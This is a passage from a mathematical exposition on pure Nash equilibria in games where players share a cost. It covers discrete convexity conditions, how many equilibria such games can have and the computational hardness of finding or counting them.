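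Best-response descent therefore seldom finds the optimum. If player 1 moves first, player 1 chooses the same number as player 2, or a number within one of it if player 2's number is 0 or 6. Descent then ends at (3, 3) only if player 2 starts at 3.

### Checking one step up and one step down

Finding these equilibria does not require comparing each profile with all twelve that a single player can reach from it. Murota and Tamura (2022), in *Recent Progress on Integrally Convex Functions*, define convexity for a function f of one whole number by the inequality

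f(k − 1) + f(k + 1) ≥ 2f(k) for every k.

When f is convex on the whole numbers, each step up adds at least as much to f as the step before it. If the step from k to k + 1 does not lower f, no later step up does either, so no number above k gives a lower value than k. The same argument works downwards. So when the shared cost is convex in each player's own choice, a profile is an equilibrium if no player can lower the cost by changing their number by one.

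Iimura and Watanabe (2012), in *Existence of a pure strategy equilibrium in finite symmetric games*, turn this into a simple test for equilibrium. They give each player +1 if one step up would help, −1 if one step down would help, and 0 otherwise. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when every player has a 0. In the pair game this takes at most four comparisons per profile, even if the players could choose any number up to 1,000. Without convexity in a player's own choice, the test can fail. For example, if the choices 0, 1 and 2 cost 1, 2 and 0, a player at 0 loses by moving to 1 but gains by moving to 2.

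The one-step check also gives a formula for the equilibria. Replace the weight 10 in the pair game with a positive number a and the target 6 with any s from 0 to 12. If one player leaves (k, k) by a single step, the cost changes by a + 1 + 2(2k − s) for a step up and by a + 1 − 2(2k − s) for a step down. Neither change is negative exactly when

|2k − s| ≤ (a + 1)/2.

For a = 10 and s = 6, the right side is 5.5, so k can be any whole number from 1 to 5. With s still at 6, (3, 3) is the only equilibrium of the form (k, k) when a is below 3. There are three such equilibria when a reaches 3, five when it reaches 7, and all seven when it is 11 or more. Changing the target can also add equilibria. For a = 10 and s = 5 there are six, from (0, 0) to (5, 5), and two of them, (2, 2) and (3, 3), tie for the optimum at a cost of 5.

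No other profiles are equilibria if a is greater than 1. Suppose player 1's number exceeds player 2's by d. If player 1 alone lowers their number by 1, or player 2 alone raises theirs by 1, the mismatch shrinks by 1, but these moves change the total in opposite directions. The two changes in cost add up to 2 − 2a(2d − 1), which is negative because a > 1 and d ≥ 1, so at least one player gains by moving.

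The harm done by whole units depends on their size. If the players may choose multiples of a smaller unit h, the condition becomes |2k − s| ≤ h(a + 1)/2. In the pair game with h = 0.1, there are still five equilibria, from (2.8, 2.8) to (3.2, 3.2), but the worst costs 4.16 instead of 20. Reducing h further does not reduce the number of equilibria, but it moves them closer to (3, 3), and their extra cost shrinks with the square of h.

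### Two choices per player

When every player has only two choices, requiring the shared cost to be convex rules out no cost function. If the choices are numbered 0 and 1, the profiles of n players are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. For any cost f on these corners, there is a smooth, strictly convex function on the whole cube that equals f at every corner.

The first step fills in the cube. For numbers x_1 to x_n between 0 and 1, let F(x) be the expected cost if each player i independently chooses 1 with probability x_i. F equals f at the corners and is linear in each x_i separately. It is smooth but usually not convex. The second step adds a bowl:

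G(x) = F(x) + λ Σ_i x_i(x_i − 1).

The added term is zero whenever every x_i is 0 or 1, so it does not change the costs at the corners of the cube. Inside the cube, it adds 2λ to each player's own second derivative and does not change the mixed derivatives. Since the mixed derivatives of F are bounded on the cube, we can choose λ large enough that, at every point and for every player, 2λ exceeds the sum of the absolute values of that player's mixed derivatives with the others. G is then strictly convex.

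For the two hikers, F is the expected cost 3 + 7p + 7q − 16pq from the first section. Its mixed derivative is −16, so any λ above 8 is enough. With λ = 9 the result simplifies to

G(p, q) = 1 + 8(p − q)² + (p − 1)² + (q − 1)².

At the corners this gives the hikers' original costs of 1, 3, 10 and 10. If the hikers could choose any numbers from 0 to 1 and each had cost G, the only equilibrium would be (1, 1), the hut. With only the two original choices, meeting at the bridge is also an equilibrium, as before. The pair game has the same structure, since its cost equals 4 + 9(x − y)² + 2(x − 3)² + 2(y − 3)². Both costs rise slowly as the players move together away from the best choice, and steeply as their choices differ.

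So every common-cost game with two choices per player comes from restricting a smooth, strictly convex cost. Assuming such a cost doesn't limit the number or the cost of the equilibria in these games. With three or more choices per player, convexity does exclude some costs and makes the one-step check valid, but an equilibrium can still be suboptimal, as in the pair game.

### A condition that works

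Ui looked for a property of whole-number costs that does make every equilibrium optimal. The distance between two profiles is the number of single-unit steps needed to get from one to the other. Two profiles at distance two have one or two profiles between them, each a single step from both. Ui states the "larger midpoint property" for payoffs. In terms of costs, it requires that for every pair of profiles at distance two, the lowest-cost profile between them costs less than the more costly of the pair. If the pair cost the same, the profile between them must cost no more than they do.

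Ui proves that if the cost has this property and each player chooses from consecutive whole numbers, the equilibria are exactly the optima. To see why, take an equilibrium x and any other profile y, and walk from x to y one step at a time, always moving to the lowest-cost profile among those one step closer to y. The first step can't lower the cost, because x is an equilibrium. Now suppose that a step from p to q has not lowered the cost, and that the next step leads from q to r. The walk could have moved from p to any profile between p and r, so q has the lowest cost of them. Since q costs at least as much as p, the property forbids it from also costing more than r. The step to r therefore doesn't lower the cost either, and by the same reasoning no later step does, so y costs at least as much as x.

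A separable convex cost is a sum of convex functions, each depending on one player's number, and it has the property. For example, (x − 2)² + (y − 5)² is separable, and its only equilibrium is (2, 5). If two outer profiles differ by one step for each of two players, the costs of the two profiles between them have the same sum as the costs of the outer two, so the cheaper one costs no more than the outer average. If the outer profiles differ by two steps for one player, ordinary convexity is enough. Separable costs are an easy case because no player's choice affects what is best for another.

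The property also allows some interaction and does not require convexity. In another of Ui's examples, translated into costs, player 1 chooses 0, 1 or 2 and player 2 chooses 0 or 1. The costs for player 1's three choices are 0, 8 and 9 if player 2 chooses 0, and 8, 9 and 10 if player 2 chooses 1. Player 1's first step away from (0, 0) raises the cost by 8 and the second by only 1, which violates convexity, yet the property holds and (0, 0) is the only equilibrium.

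The pair game violates this property. The profiles (2, 2) and (3, 3) cost 8 and 4, and the two profiles between them, (2, 3) and (3, 2), cost 15 each. If the mismatch has weight a instead of 10, the property holds and (3, 3) is the only equilibrium exactly when a lies strictly between 1/3 and 3. At a = 3, (2, 2) and (4, 4) become equilibria. When a is small, the players can get stuck at unequal numbers. For a = 0.2, the profile (2, 4) costs 4.8, and a single step by either player towards equal numbers moves the total away from its target and raises the cost to 5.2.

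In general the property is sufficient but not necessary, since some player may still have an improving step in another direction at a profile that violates it. Checking it pair by pair means going through the whole cost table, so it is most useful when it follows from a formula for the cost.

Ui's theorem also covers games without a common cost, provided that one function gives every player the same best responses as the player's own cost does. Neyman showed that mediators draw only optimal profiles when the cost is smooth and convex. Ui left open whether a similar result holds when choices are whole numbers.

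### Discrete convexity and moves by several players

Mathematicians have defined several kinds of convexity for functions of whole numbers, many of them in a field that Kazuo Murota named discrete convex analysis. Under each definition, a local optimum is a global optimum, as with ordinary convex functions. However, checking that a point is a local optimum means also comparing it with nearby points where more than one player's choice has changed.

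*A Note on Discrete Convexity and Local Optimality* (Ui 2005) puts the main notions of discrete convexity into one scheme. Each form of convexity in the scheme corresponds to a list of permitted moves, and a profile is optimal if no move on the list improves it. Each move changes every player's number by −1, 0 or 1, and every list includes all single-player steps. The table compares the lists with the moves that an equilibrium rules out. The sign ♮ is pronounced "natural".

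| Test | Permitted moves | Moves, two players | Moves, ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | One player moves one step | 4 | 20 |
| M♮-convex cost | Also: one player steps up while another steps down | 6 | 110 |
| L♮-convex cost | Any group steps up together or down together | 6 | 2,046 |
| Integrally convex cost | Any combination of steps up and down | 8 | 59,048 |

The test for L♮-convexity takes any two profiles p and q in which some player's number is higher in p. It finds the players whose numbers in p exceed their numbers in q by the most, then lowers those numbers by one in p and raises them by one in q. A cost is L♮-convex if this never raises the combined cost of the two profiles. The pair game's cost is L♮-convex because it is a sum of convex functions of x, of y and of x − y, where x and y are the two players' numbers. For each of these quantities, the test either leaves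 its values in the two profiles unchanged or moves each one step toward the other, which can't raise the sum of a convex function's two values.

So under L♮-convexity, a profile is optimal if neither player can lower the cost alone and the two can't lower it by stepping up or down together. Of the five equilibria, only (3, 3) meets both conditions. At (2, 2), a joint step up lowers the cost from 8 to 4, but (2, 2) is still an equilibrium because neither player can lower the cost alone.

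An M♮-convex cost has the mirror-image problem. Suppose the players of the pair game must supply six items in total, with weight 10, and only mildly prefer equal shares, with weight 1:

C(x, y) = 4 + 10(x + y − 6)² + (x − y)².

This is the pair game with player 2's numbers counted backwards from 6, so its five equilibria are (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 1), with the same costs as before. Improving on (2, 4) would require player 1 to supply one more item and player 2 one fewer. The M♮ test includes this exchange, but neither player can make it alone.

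Moriguchi and Murota (2021) report in *Inclusion and Intersection Relations Between Fundamental Classes of Discrete Convex Functions* that a function is both L♮-convex and M♮-convex only if it is separable convex. The two notions therefore overlap only in the separable case, where every equilibrium is optimal.

A theorem restated in *Convexification of classes of mixed-integer sets with L♮-convexity* (2025) explains why L♮-convexity and Ui's property pull in different directions. It characterises L♮-convex functions as those that are both integrally convex and submodular. For two players, submodularity requires that

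C(x + 1, y) + C(x, y + 1) ≥ C(x, y) + C(x + 1, y + 1).

Submodularity means that the two profiles in which only one player has stepped up have a combined cost at least as high as that of the profiles before and after the joint step. Ui's property requires at least one of those in-between profiles to have a low cost. Submodularity allows this, but in the pair game the two sides of the inequality at (2, 2) are 30 and 12.

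Integral convexity connects these examples to the kinked costs of the previous section. To test for it, Murota and Tamura extend the cost to real numbers, giving each point in a unit cube the lowest value obtainable by interpolating between the cube's corners. The cost is integrally convex if this extension is convex, as it is for the pair game. The extended cost looks like a sheet folded along the diagonals, and a whole-number profile is an equilibrium of the extended game exactly when it is one of the original game. At (1, 1), the cost rises by 3 per unit if either player raises their choice alone and falls by 12 if both do, so the bad equilibria lie on diagonal kinks.

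Murota (2022) notes in *Discrete Convex Analysis* that every function on a product of two-element sets is integrally concave. Every such function is also integrally convex, so integral convexity is as uninformative in two-choice games as ordinary convexity. Integral concavity does guarantee an equilibrium in some games with conflicting interests. Iimura and Watanabe prove that a symmetric game, in which the players are interchangeable, has a pure equilibrium if the payoffs are integrally concave, and that in at least one such equilibrium no two players' chosen numbers differ by more than one.

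Symmetry matters for existence. In Iimura and Watanabe's example, one player wants the two numbers to add up to 1 and the other wants them to be equal. If the players can choose any number from 0 to 1, (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium, but if they can choose only 0 or 1, the game is matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. A finite common-cost game always has a pure equilibrium, so their theorem isn't needed to prove existence there. Their algorithm finds one quickly by starting with every player at the lowest choice and raising all the choices together until nobody wants to move. In the pair game it would stop at (1, 1), one of the two worst equilibria.

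### When loads are convex

M-convexity does guarantee optimal equilibria in some games, provided the right quantities are M-convex. *Congestion Games Viewed from M-convexity* (Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues, 2015) studies drivers who travel from the same start to the same destination on roads whose cost rises with the number of drivers. These are potential games. For each road, the potential adds up the cost to a driver using it alone, the cost to each driver when two use it, and so on up to the actual number of drivers.

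Fujishige and colleagues consider only games in which every driver may use every route and the network is built from single roads by placing two networks side by side between the same endpoints or adding a road at the start or end of a network. They describe a profile by the number of drivers on each route and show that the potential is M-convex in these numbers. M-convexity is the version of M♮-convexity for a fixed total, here the number of drivers. An M-convex function is at its minimum if moving one unit from one route to another cannot lower it. A single driver who changes route makes exactly such a move, so every equilibrium in these games minimises the potential.

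Suppose four drivers choose between road A, which costs each user 1 per driver on it, and road B, which costs each user 2 per driver on it. The potential is 20 if all four take B. If they reconsider one after another, the first three switch to A, and the potential falls to 13, 9 and then 8, the lowest of any split. The fourth stays on B, where the driver's cost is 2, because switching to A would raise it to 4. There are four equilibria, one for each driver who might be left on B, all with the same potential.

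Dimitris Fotakis had already shown that in such networks each driver needs to reconsider only once, in any order, and Fujishige and colleagues trace this to M-convexity. They also prove a converse for functions that have a convex extension and are finite only on a bounded set of non-negative whole-number loads. If this one-pass procedure minimises such a function, and still does so after any linear term is added, the function must be M-convex.

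The argument works only when every driver can use the same routes. If one driver can use only routes A and B and another only B and C, shifting a unit of load from A to C can require the first to move from A to B and the second from B to C, which is again a change that neither can make alone.

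## How many pure equilibria there can be

The pair game has a mismatch weight of 10 and five equilibria among its 49 profiles. With a weight above 11, it would have seven. No cost function on a seven-by-seven table can produce more than seven if every player always has a single best response, which is guaranteed when no two profiles have the same cost.

### A ceiling on the number

If two equilibria differ only in player i's strategy, both of player i's strategies are best responses to the same choices by the other players, so the two profiles must have the same cost. In a two-player game with no ties in cost, each row and each column of the cost table therefore contains at most one equilibrium, and a seven-by-seven table contains at most seven.

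With more players, sort the profiles into groups that agree on everything except player i's strategy. Each group has as many profiles as player i has strategies, and at most one of them is an equilibrium. The same holds for every player, and the player with the most strategies gives the lowest bound:

number of equilibria ≤ number of profiles / size of the largest strategy set.

McLennan (1997), in *The maximal generic number of pure Nash equilibria*, proved this for finite games, whether or not the players share a cost. Twenty players with two choices each have 1,048,576 profiles, so they can have at most 524,288 equilibria. The condition on ties is needed because if all profiles cost the same, every one is an equilibrium.

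McLennan also proved that some games reach the bound, and some of these are common-cost games. Number each player's strategies from 0, and let K be the size of the largest strategy set. Give every profile whose strategy numbers sum to a multiple of K a cost between 0 and 1, and every other profile a cost between 2 and 3, with no two costs equal. A player who deviates alone from a low-cost profile changes the sum by at least 1 and at most K − 1, so the sum is no longer a multiple of K and the cost rises, which makes every low-cost profile an equilibrium. Whatever the others do, exactly one strategy of a player with K strategies makes the sum a multiple of K, so low-cost profiles make up 1/K of the total.

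With two choices per player, this is like a hall lamp with twenty switches, one per player, where flipping any switch changes whether the lamp is on. The lamp is on in half of all combinations of switch positions. If everybody wants light, each of these combinations is an equilibrium, because anyone who flips a switch alone turns the lamp off.

The upper bound on the number of equilibria does not limit how much worse than the optimum they can be. The 524,288 low-cost profiles could cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 524,288, with every other profile costing more than a million. The game would then have one optimum, and its worst equilibrium would cost 524,288 times as much.

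### Costs in random order

Games that reach the ceiling are specially built. For a more typical number, suppose the costs of the profiles are in random order, with all orders equally likely. If n players have K strategies each, unilateral moves from a profile lead to n(K − 1) others. The profile is an equilibrium if it is the cheapest in this group of n(K − 1) + 1, and each member of the group is equally likely to be the cheapest. The average number of equilibria is therefore

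Kⁿ / (n(K − 1) + 1).

For 20 players with two strategies each, the average is 1,048,576/21, or about 49,932, which is a little under a tenth of the upper bound. For ten players with five strategies each, the average is about 238,000.

*On the Distribution of the Number of Local Minima*, by Baldi, Rinott and Stein, treats the profiles as points of a network linked by unilateral moves, and also derives the variance of the number of equilibria. With two choices per player, the variance is 2ⁿ⁻¹(n − 1)/(n + 1)², so for 20 players the standard deviation is only about 150. The number is approximately normal, so nearly all cost orders produce between 49,500 and 50,400 equilibria.

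In a two-player game with m and n strategies, a cell is an equilibrium if it has the lowest cost of the m + n − 1 cells in its row and column. The average number of equilibria is therefore mn/(m + n − 1), as Stanford (1999) showed in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in finite common payoffs games*. If one player has many more strategies than the other, the average is close to the maximum. With 3 strategies against 1,000 it is 2.99, because the lowest-cost cell in a row of 1,000 nearly always has a lower cost than the two other cells in its column. In square tables the average is about half the maximum.

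Roberts, in *Pure Nash Equilibria of Coordination Matrix Games*, found the whole distribution. The chance of exactly k equilibria is

k · (m choose k) · (n choose k) · (m − 1)!(n − 1)! / (m + n − 1)!.

The proof first calculates the probability that w given cells, no two in the same row or column, are all equilibria with their costs in a given order. The cell with the highest cost must have the lowest cost of the m + n − 1 cells in its row and column. The cell with the next highest cost must have the lowest cost of the 2(m + n − 2) cells in its own row and column and those of the first cell, and so on. These events are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Summing over all choices of cells and orders gives the average number of sets of w equilibria, and inclusion–exclusion then gives the probability of each exact number of equilibria.

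For a ten-by-ten table the mean is 5.26, and the chances are as follows.

| Number of equilibria | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011% |
| 2 | 0.44% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 34.4% |
| 6 | 28.6% |
| 7 | 10.9% |
| 8 | 1.8% |
| 9 | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.001% |

Only about one game in 9,200 has the optimum as its single equilibrium. The pair game does no better than a random table in this respect, although its cost is convex. Seven-by-seven tables in random order average 3.8 equilibria, and only 21 per cent have five or more.

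### How far down the ranking the equilibria lie

In a ten-by-ten table, 81 cells lie outside the row and column of any given equilibrium. The 19 cells in that row and column, including the equilibrium, leave 20 places in the cost ranking. Each of the 81 cells is equally likely to fall into any of these places, and only one place is below the equilibrium. On average, then, 81/20 or about four cells have a lower cost than the equilibrium. The same calculation for 20 players with two choices each gives about 47,700 profiles with a lower cost, even though an average equilibrium in that game is better than 95 per cent of all profiles.

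Roberts studied how the position in the ranking worsens from one equilibrium to the next. Suppose one player has m strategies and the other has a very large number. The uth-cheapest equilibrium then has an average rank of

u + 1/(m − 1) + 2/(m − 2) + … + (u − 1)/(m − u + 1).

When one player has m = 10 strategies and the other has very many, the second-lowest-cost equilibrium has an average rank of 2.1 among all cells ordered by cost, the fifth 6.5 and the tenth 29.3. The player with ten strategies chooses the row, and we go through the cells in order of increasing cost. Because there are so many columns, each new cell almost certainly lies in a new column, so it is an equilibrium exactly when its row is also new. As more rows have an equilibrium, it takes more cells on average to find the next. In a large square table with u rows and the maximum of u equilibria, the highest-cost equilibrium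 has an average rank of about u(ln 2u + 0.577)/2, which is roughly 290 out of 10,000 cells in a 100 by 100 table.

The extra cost of a worse-ranked outcome depends on how the costs are distributed. If they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an equilibrium in a ten-by-ten table costs 0.05 on average, and the optimum costs about 0.01. Roberts gives a more extreme case, using payoffs instead of costs, in which the density falls in proportion to the inverse square of the payoff, so very high payoffs are rare but not negligible. In half of all large games of this kind, the best payoff is more than twice the second best.

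### When the players' costs differ

These numbers are large because the players share a cost. If each player's costs are independent of the others', a profile is an equilibrium when every player has the lowest of their own K costs, which has probability 1/Kⁿ. There are Kⁿ profiles, so the average number of equilibria is exactly 1 however large the game. Imelda Powers showed in 1990 that the distribution of the number tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as at least two players have more and more strategies. About 37 per cent of large games then have no pure equilibrium, 37 per cent have one and 18 per cent have two.

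Two players' costs can be related in several ways other than full conflict or a common cost, some of which fall between the two. The averages below, for n strategies per player, come from a comparison by Karelas and colleagues.

| Relation between the two players' costs | Average number of equilibria | Ten strategies each |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss | (n!)²/(2n − 1)! | 0.0001 |
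| Independent | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetric: the players can swap roles | 2 − 1/n | 1.9 |
| Common cost | n²/(2n − 1) | 5.26 |

The first formula also gives the probability, under Roberts's distribution, that a common-cost game has exactly one pure equilibrium. So a ten-by-ten zero-sum game is as unlikely to have a pure equilibrium as a ten-by-ten common-cost game is to have only one.

Rinott and Scarsini (2000), in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*, let the players' payoffs in the same profile depend on one another, while payoffs in different profiles stay independent. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019), in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, summarise the result for normally distributed payoffs with the same correlation between any two players. As the game grows, the number of equilibria goes to zero if the correlation is negative,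 grows without limit if it is positive, and follows the Poisson law only if it is zero.

A simpler model shows why a little agreement is enough. In Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, the two players have the same payoff in each profile with probability p and independent payoffs otherwise. A profile where they agree is an equilibrium if its one payoff beats the m + n − 2 others in its row and column, which has probability 1/(m + n − 1). A profile where they don't agree has to pass two separate tests, with probability 1/(mn). The average number is therefore

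p · mn/(m + n − 1) + (1 − p).

With p = 0.1 this is only 1.4 in a ten-by-ten game, but 51 in a game of 1,000 by 1,000. Large games can thus have many equilibria even when the players' interests are only partly shared. The counts for common costs carry over to potential games. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (2024) uses the fact that the ratio of equilibria to strategies per player in such games tends to one half.

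Ties can also produce many equilibria when players have no shared interest. Amiet and colleagues consider N players with two choices each and independent payoffs, where α is the probability that two payoffs are equal. A player has no reason to switch when the payoffs are equal, so each player is content with a given profile with probability (1 + α)/2, and the average number of equilibria is (1 + α)ᴺ. If a fair coin toss sets each payoff, α is one half and 20 players have about 3,325 equilibria on average. An equilibrium is strict if any player who switched alone would lose, and in large games of this kind almost none of the equilibria are strict.

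### Convex costs with two choices

When each player has two choices, all the results for common costs also hold for convex costs, because for any costs at the corners of a cube, some smooth, strictly convex function takes those values. Twenty such players with a shared convex cost can have 524,288 equilibria, and they have about 49,932 on average if all orderings of the costs are equally likely.

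A quadratic cost does lower the maximum number of strict equilibria. Spink (2013), in *Local Maxima of Quadratic Boolean Functions*, proved that a quadratic function of n two-way choices has at most (n choose ⌊n/2⌋) strict local maxima, where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. Applying this result to the negative of a quadratic cost gives the same bound on the number of strict equilibria. For three players the bound is 3 instead of 4, and for 20 players it is 184,756.

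Spink's proof uses the fact that a player's extra cost for choosing 1 instead of 0 is a linear function of the others' choices. Suppose all its coefficients are positive, so that 1 becomes less attractive as more of the others choose it. If the player chooses 1 in one strict equilibrium, and everybody else who chooses 1 in a second strict equilibrium also does so in the first, then the player must choose 1 in the second too. If this is true for every player, the set of players who choose 1 in one strict equilibrium never contains the set who choose 1 in another. By Sperner's theorem, a classical result about families of sets, there are then at most (n choose ⌊n/2⌋) strict equilibria. Coefficients with mixed signs require relabelling the choices differently for different players, and for that Spink had to generalise Sperner's theorem.

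A convex cost reaches this bound. Suppose 20 volunteers each decide whether to come to an event that needs ten, and the shared cost is the square of the difference between the number who come and ten. Every group of exactly ten is an equilibrium, and all 184,756 are optimal. If the shared cost also includes travel costs of 0.01 for the first volunteer, 0.02 for the second and so on up to 0.20, it is still convex. The equilibria are the same, because having one volunteer too many or too few adds 1 to the cost, and no trip adds more than 0.20. But the only optimum is for the first ten volunteers to come, which costs 0.55, while the worst equilibrium costs 1.55.

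### Random quadratic costs

Quadratic costs with random coefficients typically have far fewer equilibria than this. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a physics model of disordered magnets, each of n players chooses one of two sides. Every pair of players has a weight, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The shared cost is the sum of these weights, with a minus sign for pairs on opposite sides. Adding the bowl from the previous section makes this cost convex and keeps it quadratic, without changing it at the corners.

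Addario-Berry, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Local optima of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, proved that the average number of equilibria grows like e^(0.199n), or by about 22 per cent for each additional player. When one player switches sides, the change in cost is normally distributed around zero, so it is an increase with probability one half. If these n changes were independent, a profile would be an equilibrium with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the average number would be 1, just as for players with independent payoffs. But any two players share the weight between them, which gives their changes a correlation of 1/(n − 1). Each correlation is tiny when n is large, but there are enough pairs of players to make the average grow exponentially.

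The number of equilibria still grows much more slowly than when costs are in random order. For 100 players, the rate e^(0.199n) suggests a few hundred million equilibria, against about 10²⁸ for random order. In the quadratic model, a switch by one player leaves most pairs of players unchanged, so neighbouring profiles have similar costs and a profile seldom has a lower cost than all its neighbours.

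Addario-Berry and colleagues also found that a typical equilibrium costs about −0.506 n^(3/2), while the optimum costs about −0.763 n^(3/2) and an average profile costs 0. A typical equilibrium thus achieves about two thirds of the possible saving. They point out that equilibria reached by descent need not have the same distribution as profiles that happen to be equilibria, so players who reach one by descent may do better or worse on average.

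Number partitioning is a quadratic problem whose cost is already convex. Each player puts an item on one of two piles, and the shared cost is the square of the difference between the piles' total sizes. If the difference is D, moving an item of size s from the larger pile changes it to |D − 2s|, which lowers the cost exactly when s < D. A profile is therefore an equilibrium when no item on the larger pile is smaller than D.

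For items of sizes 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, eight of the 32 profiles are equilibria. Two have equal piles, with 8 and 7 on one side, two have piles that differ by 2, and four have piles that differ by 4. With many items of random size, the average number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of items n. *Algorithmic Obstructions in the Random Number Partitioning Problem* (2021) shows that, for any ε between 0 and 1, this holds even if only equilibria with a difference below 2^(−εn) are counted, though the growth rate falls linearly as ε rises. Players who move one item at a time can end up at any of these equilibria.

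### Ten copies of the pair game

With three or more choices per player, the average number of equilibria for a random order no longer describes convex games. Two-player games can still reach the maximum number, as the pair game does with a larger mismatch weight. With more players, putting small games side by side is enough to produce many equilibria.

Let 20 players form ten pairs. Each pair plays the pair game, and each player's cost is the sum of the ten pair costs. The sum is convex because each of its terms is. A player who moves alone changes only one term, so a profile is an equilibrium exactly when each pair is at one of its five equilibria. The game therefore has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 equilibria.

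The only optimum among these equilibria is the profile in which everybody supplies three items, which costs 40. The worst equilibria cost 200. There are 1,024 of them, because each pair can play either (1, 1) or (5, 5).

The ten-copy game has almost ten million equilibria, but they are only about one in eight billion of its 7²⁰ profiles, so someone who tested profiles at random would be unlikely to find one. If the costs were in random order, the share would be one in 121.

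## Counting equilibria without checking every profile

The equilibria of the ten-copy game are easy to count because the game splits into ten separate pairs. Every fast way of counting relies on similar structure.

### How far brute force goes

If n players have K strategies each, there are Kⁿ profiles, and checking whether one is an equilibrium takes at most n(K − 1) comparisons, one for each unilateral move. With ten players and five strategies each, checking every profile takes at most 390,625,000 comparisons, or less than half a second at a billion comparisons per second. At that speed, checking the ten-copy game, which has about 80 million billion profiles, would take about 300 years. With two strategies each, checking takes about half a minute for 30 players and more than 2,000 years for 60.

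Checking each profile faster is not enough when there are too many profiles. The one-step check for convex costs only reduces the 300 years to about 100. This can happen even with two players, since the pair game would have 10¹⁸ profiles if its numbers went up to a billion.

Checking every profile is slow only relative to a short description of the game. If the full cost table is given, checking every cell is not much more work than reading it. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) note in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that this makes pure equilibria easy to find when there are few players. Most of the hardness results below concern games described by a formula or a network, whose tables would be exponentially longer than the description.

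### Why no general shortcut is known

A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The class PLS (polynomial local search) contains problems of finding a solution that no allowed change can improve, such as a profile whose cost no player can lower by moving alone. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Nobody has found an efficient method for any PLS-complete problem.

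Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in network congestion games, where players choose routes and the delay on each road depends on how many use it. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, recount this theorem and a similar one by Cai and Daskalakis on network coordination games. In those games, each link joins two players who get the same payoff from it, and a player's total payoff is the sum over their links. The sum of the link payoffs is a potential, so Cai and Daskalakis's theorem also covers common-cost games whose cost is a sum of terms that each depend on two players' choices.

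Convexity doesn't make an equilibrium easier to find when choices are whole numbers. Schäffer and Yannakakis showed in 1991 that the search is PLS-complete even with only two choices per player. Adding a bowl-shaped term, as before, turns the cost in any of their games into a strictly convex quadratic with the same equilibria.

Allowing players to randomise doesn't remove the difficulty either. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete in both kinds of network game, even if delays are proportional to the number of users or players have only two actions. CLS is the set of problems in both PLS and PPAD, the class that covers mixed equilibria in games with conflicting interests. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of finding a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum of a quadratic function on a box. Costs in a network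 coordination game contain products of different players' probabilities but no squares, so the proof replaces each square with a product of two copies of the variable.

The two copies may disagree at an equilibrium, so the proof adds control players. If some control player randomises, the corresponding copies agree and give a solution of the original problem. If none does, the control players' choices are a local minimum of a version of the problem on a fine grid, which also gives a solution.

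The same theorem applies to some of the separately convex costs discussed earlier. Suppose each player chooses a number from 0 to 1, and the shared cost is a sum of terms that each involve either one player's number or the product of two different players' numbers. Finding an equilibrium of this game is CLS-complete. If the cost is differentiable and jointly convex, however, standard convex optimisation methods approximate an equilibrium efficiently.

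Counting equilibria can be hard even when finding one is easy. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that are easy to check, such as the truth assignments that satisfy a logical formula. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in #P. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that counting Nash equilibria is #P-hard even in symmetric two-player games. They turn a formula with n variables into a game with one equilibrium for each satisfying assignment, plus one more. In the equilibrium for a given assignment, both players name each of its n truth values with probability 1/n. These equilibria are mixed and the players don't share a cost, so the theorem doesn't settle how hard it is to count the pure equilibria of a common-cost game.

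Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020) come closer in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*. They build a congestion game with polynomial costs that imitates a logic circuit. Each gate has a player whose best choice is the gate's correct output, and each input has a player who is content with either value. Every setting of the inputs therefore belongs to exactly one equilibrium, and it is NP-hard to decide whether the output player chooses 1 in any of them. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers are easy to verify.) This result holds for players of equal weight, whose games have a potential, so it also holds for common-cost games.

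A congestion game whose players have unequal weights may have no pure equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues attach such a game to the circuit so that an equilibrium exists only for inputs on which the circuit outputs 1. Counting the equilibria then means counting these inputs, which is #P-hard. The result also holds for approximate equilibria, in which no player can cut their own cost by more than a given factor, as long as that factor is not too large.

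Counting pure equilibria is also #P-hard when the players share a cost. Suppose the operators of n radio stations each decide whether to go on air, and some pairs of stations interfere with each other. Every silent station costs every operator 1, and every interfering pair on air costs every operator 2. An operator then does best to broadcast exactly when no station that interferes with theirs is on air. The equilibria are therefore the maximal sets of stations that contain no interfering pair, and counting such sets is #P-hard.

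Graph theorists call these maximal independent sets, and counting them is a classic #P-complete problem. To find one, the operators can simply take turns, each going on air if it would not interfere with those already on air. Adding a bowl again makes the cost convex, so counting is hard even for convex quadratic costs with two choices per player.

The best equilibrium of a common-cost game is its optimum, which can be hard to find as well. In number partitioning, deciding whether some equilibrium has two equal piles is a well-known NP-complete problem. Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern showed in 2001 that a game can be hard to optimise even when its description lists every possible course of play. In their games, chance moves first, each player then moves once, and all players get the same payoff. Deciding whether some joint strategy reaches a given expected payoff in these games is NP-complete.

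### Splitting the game into parts

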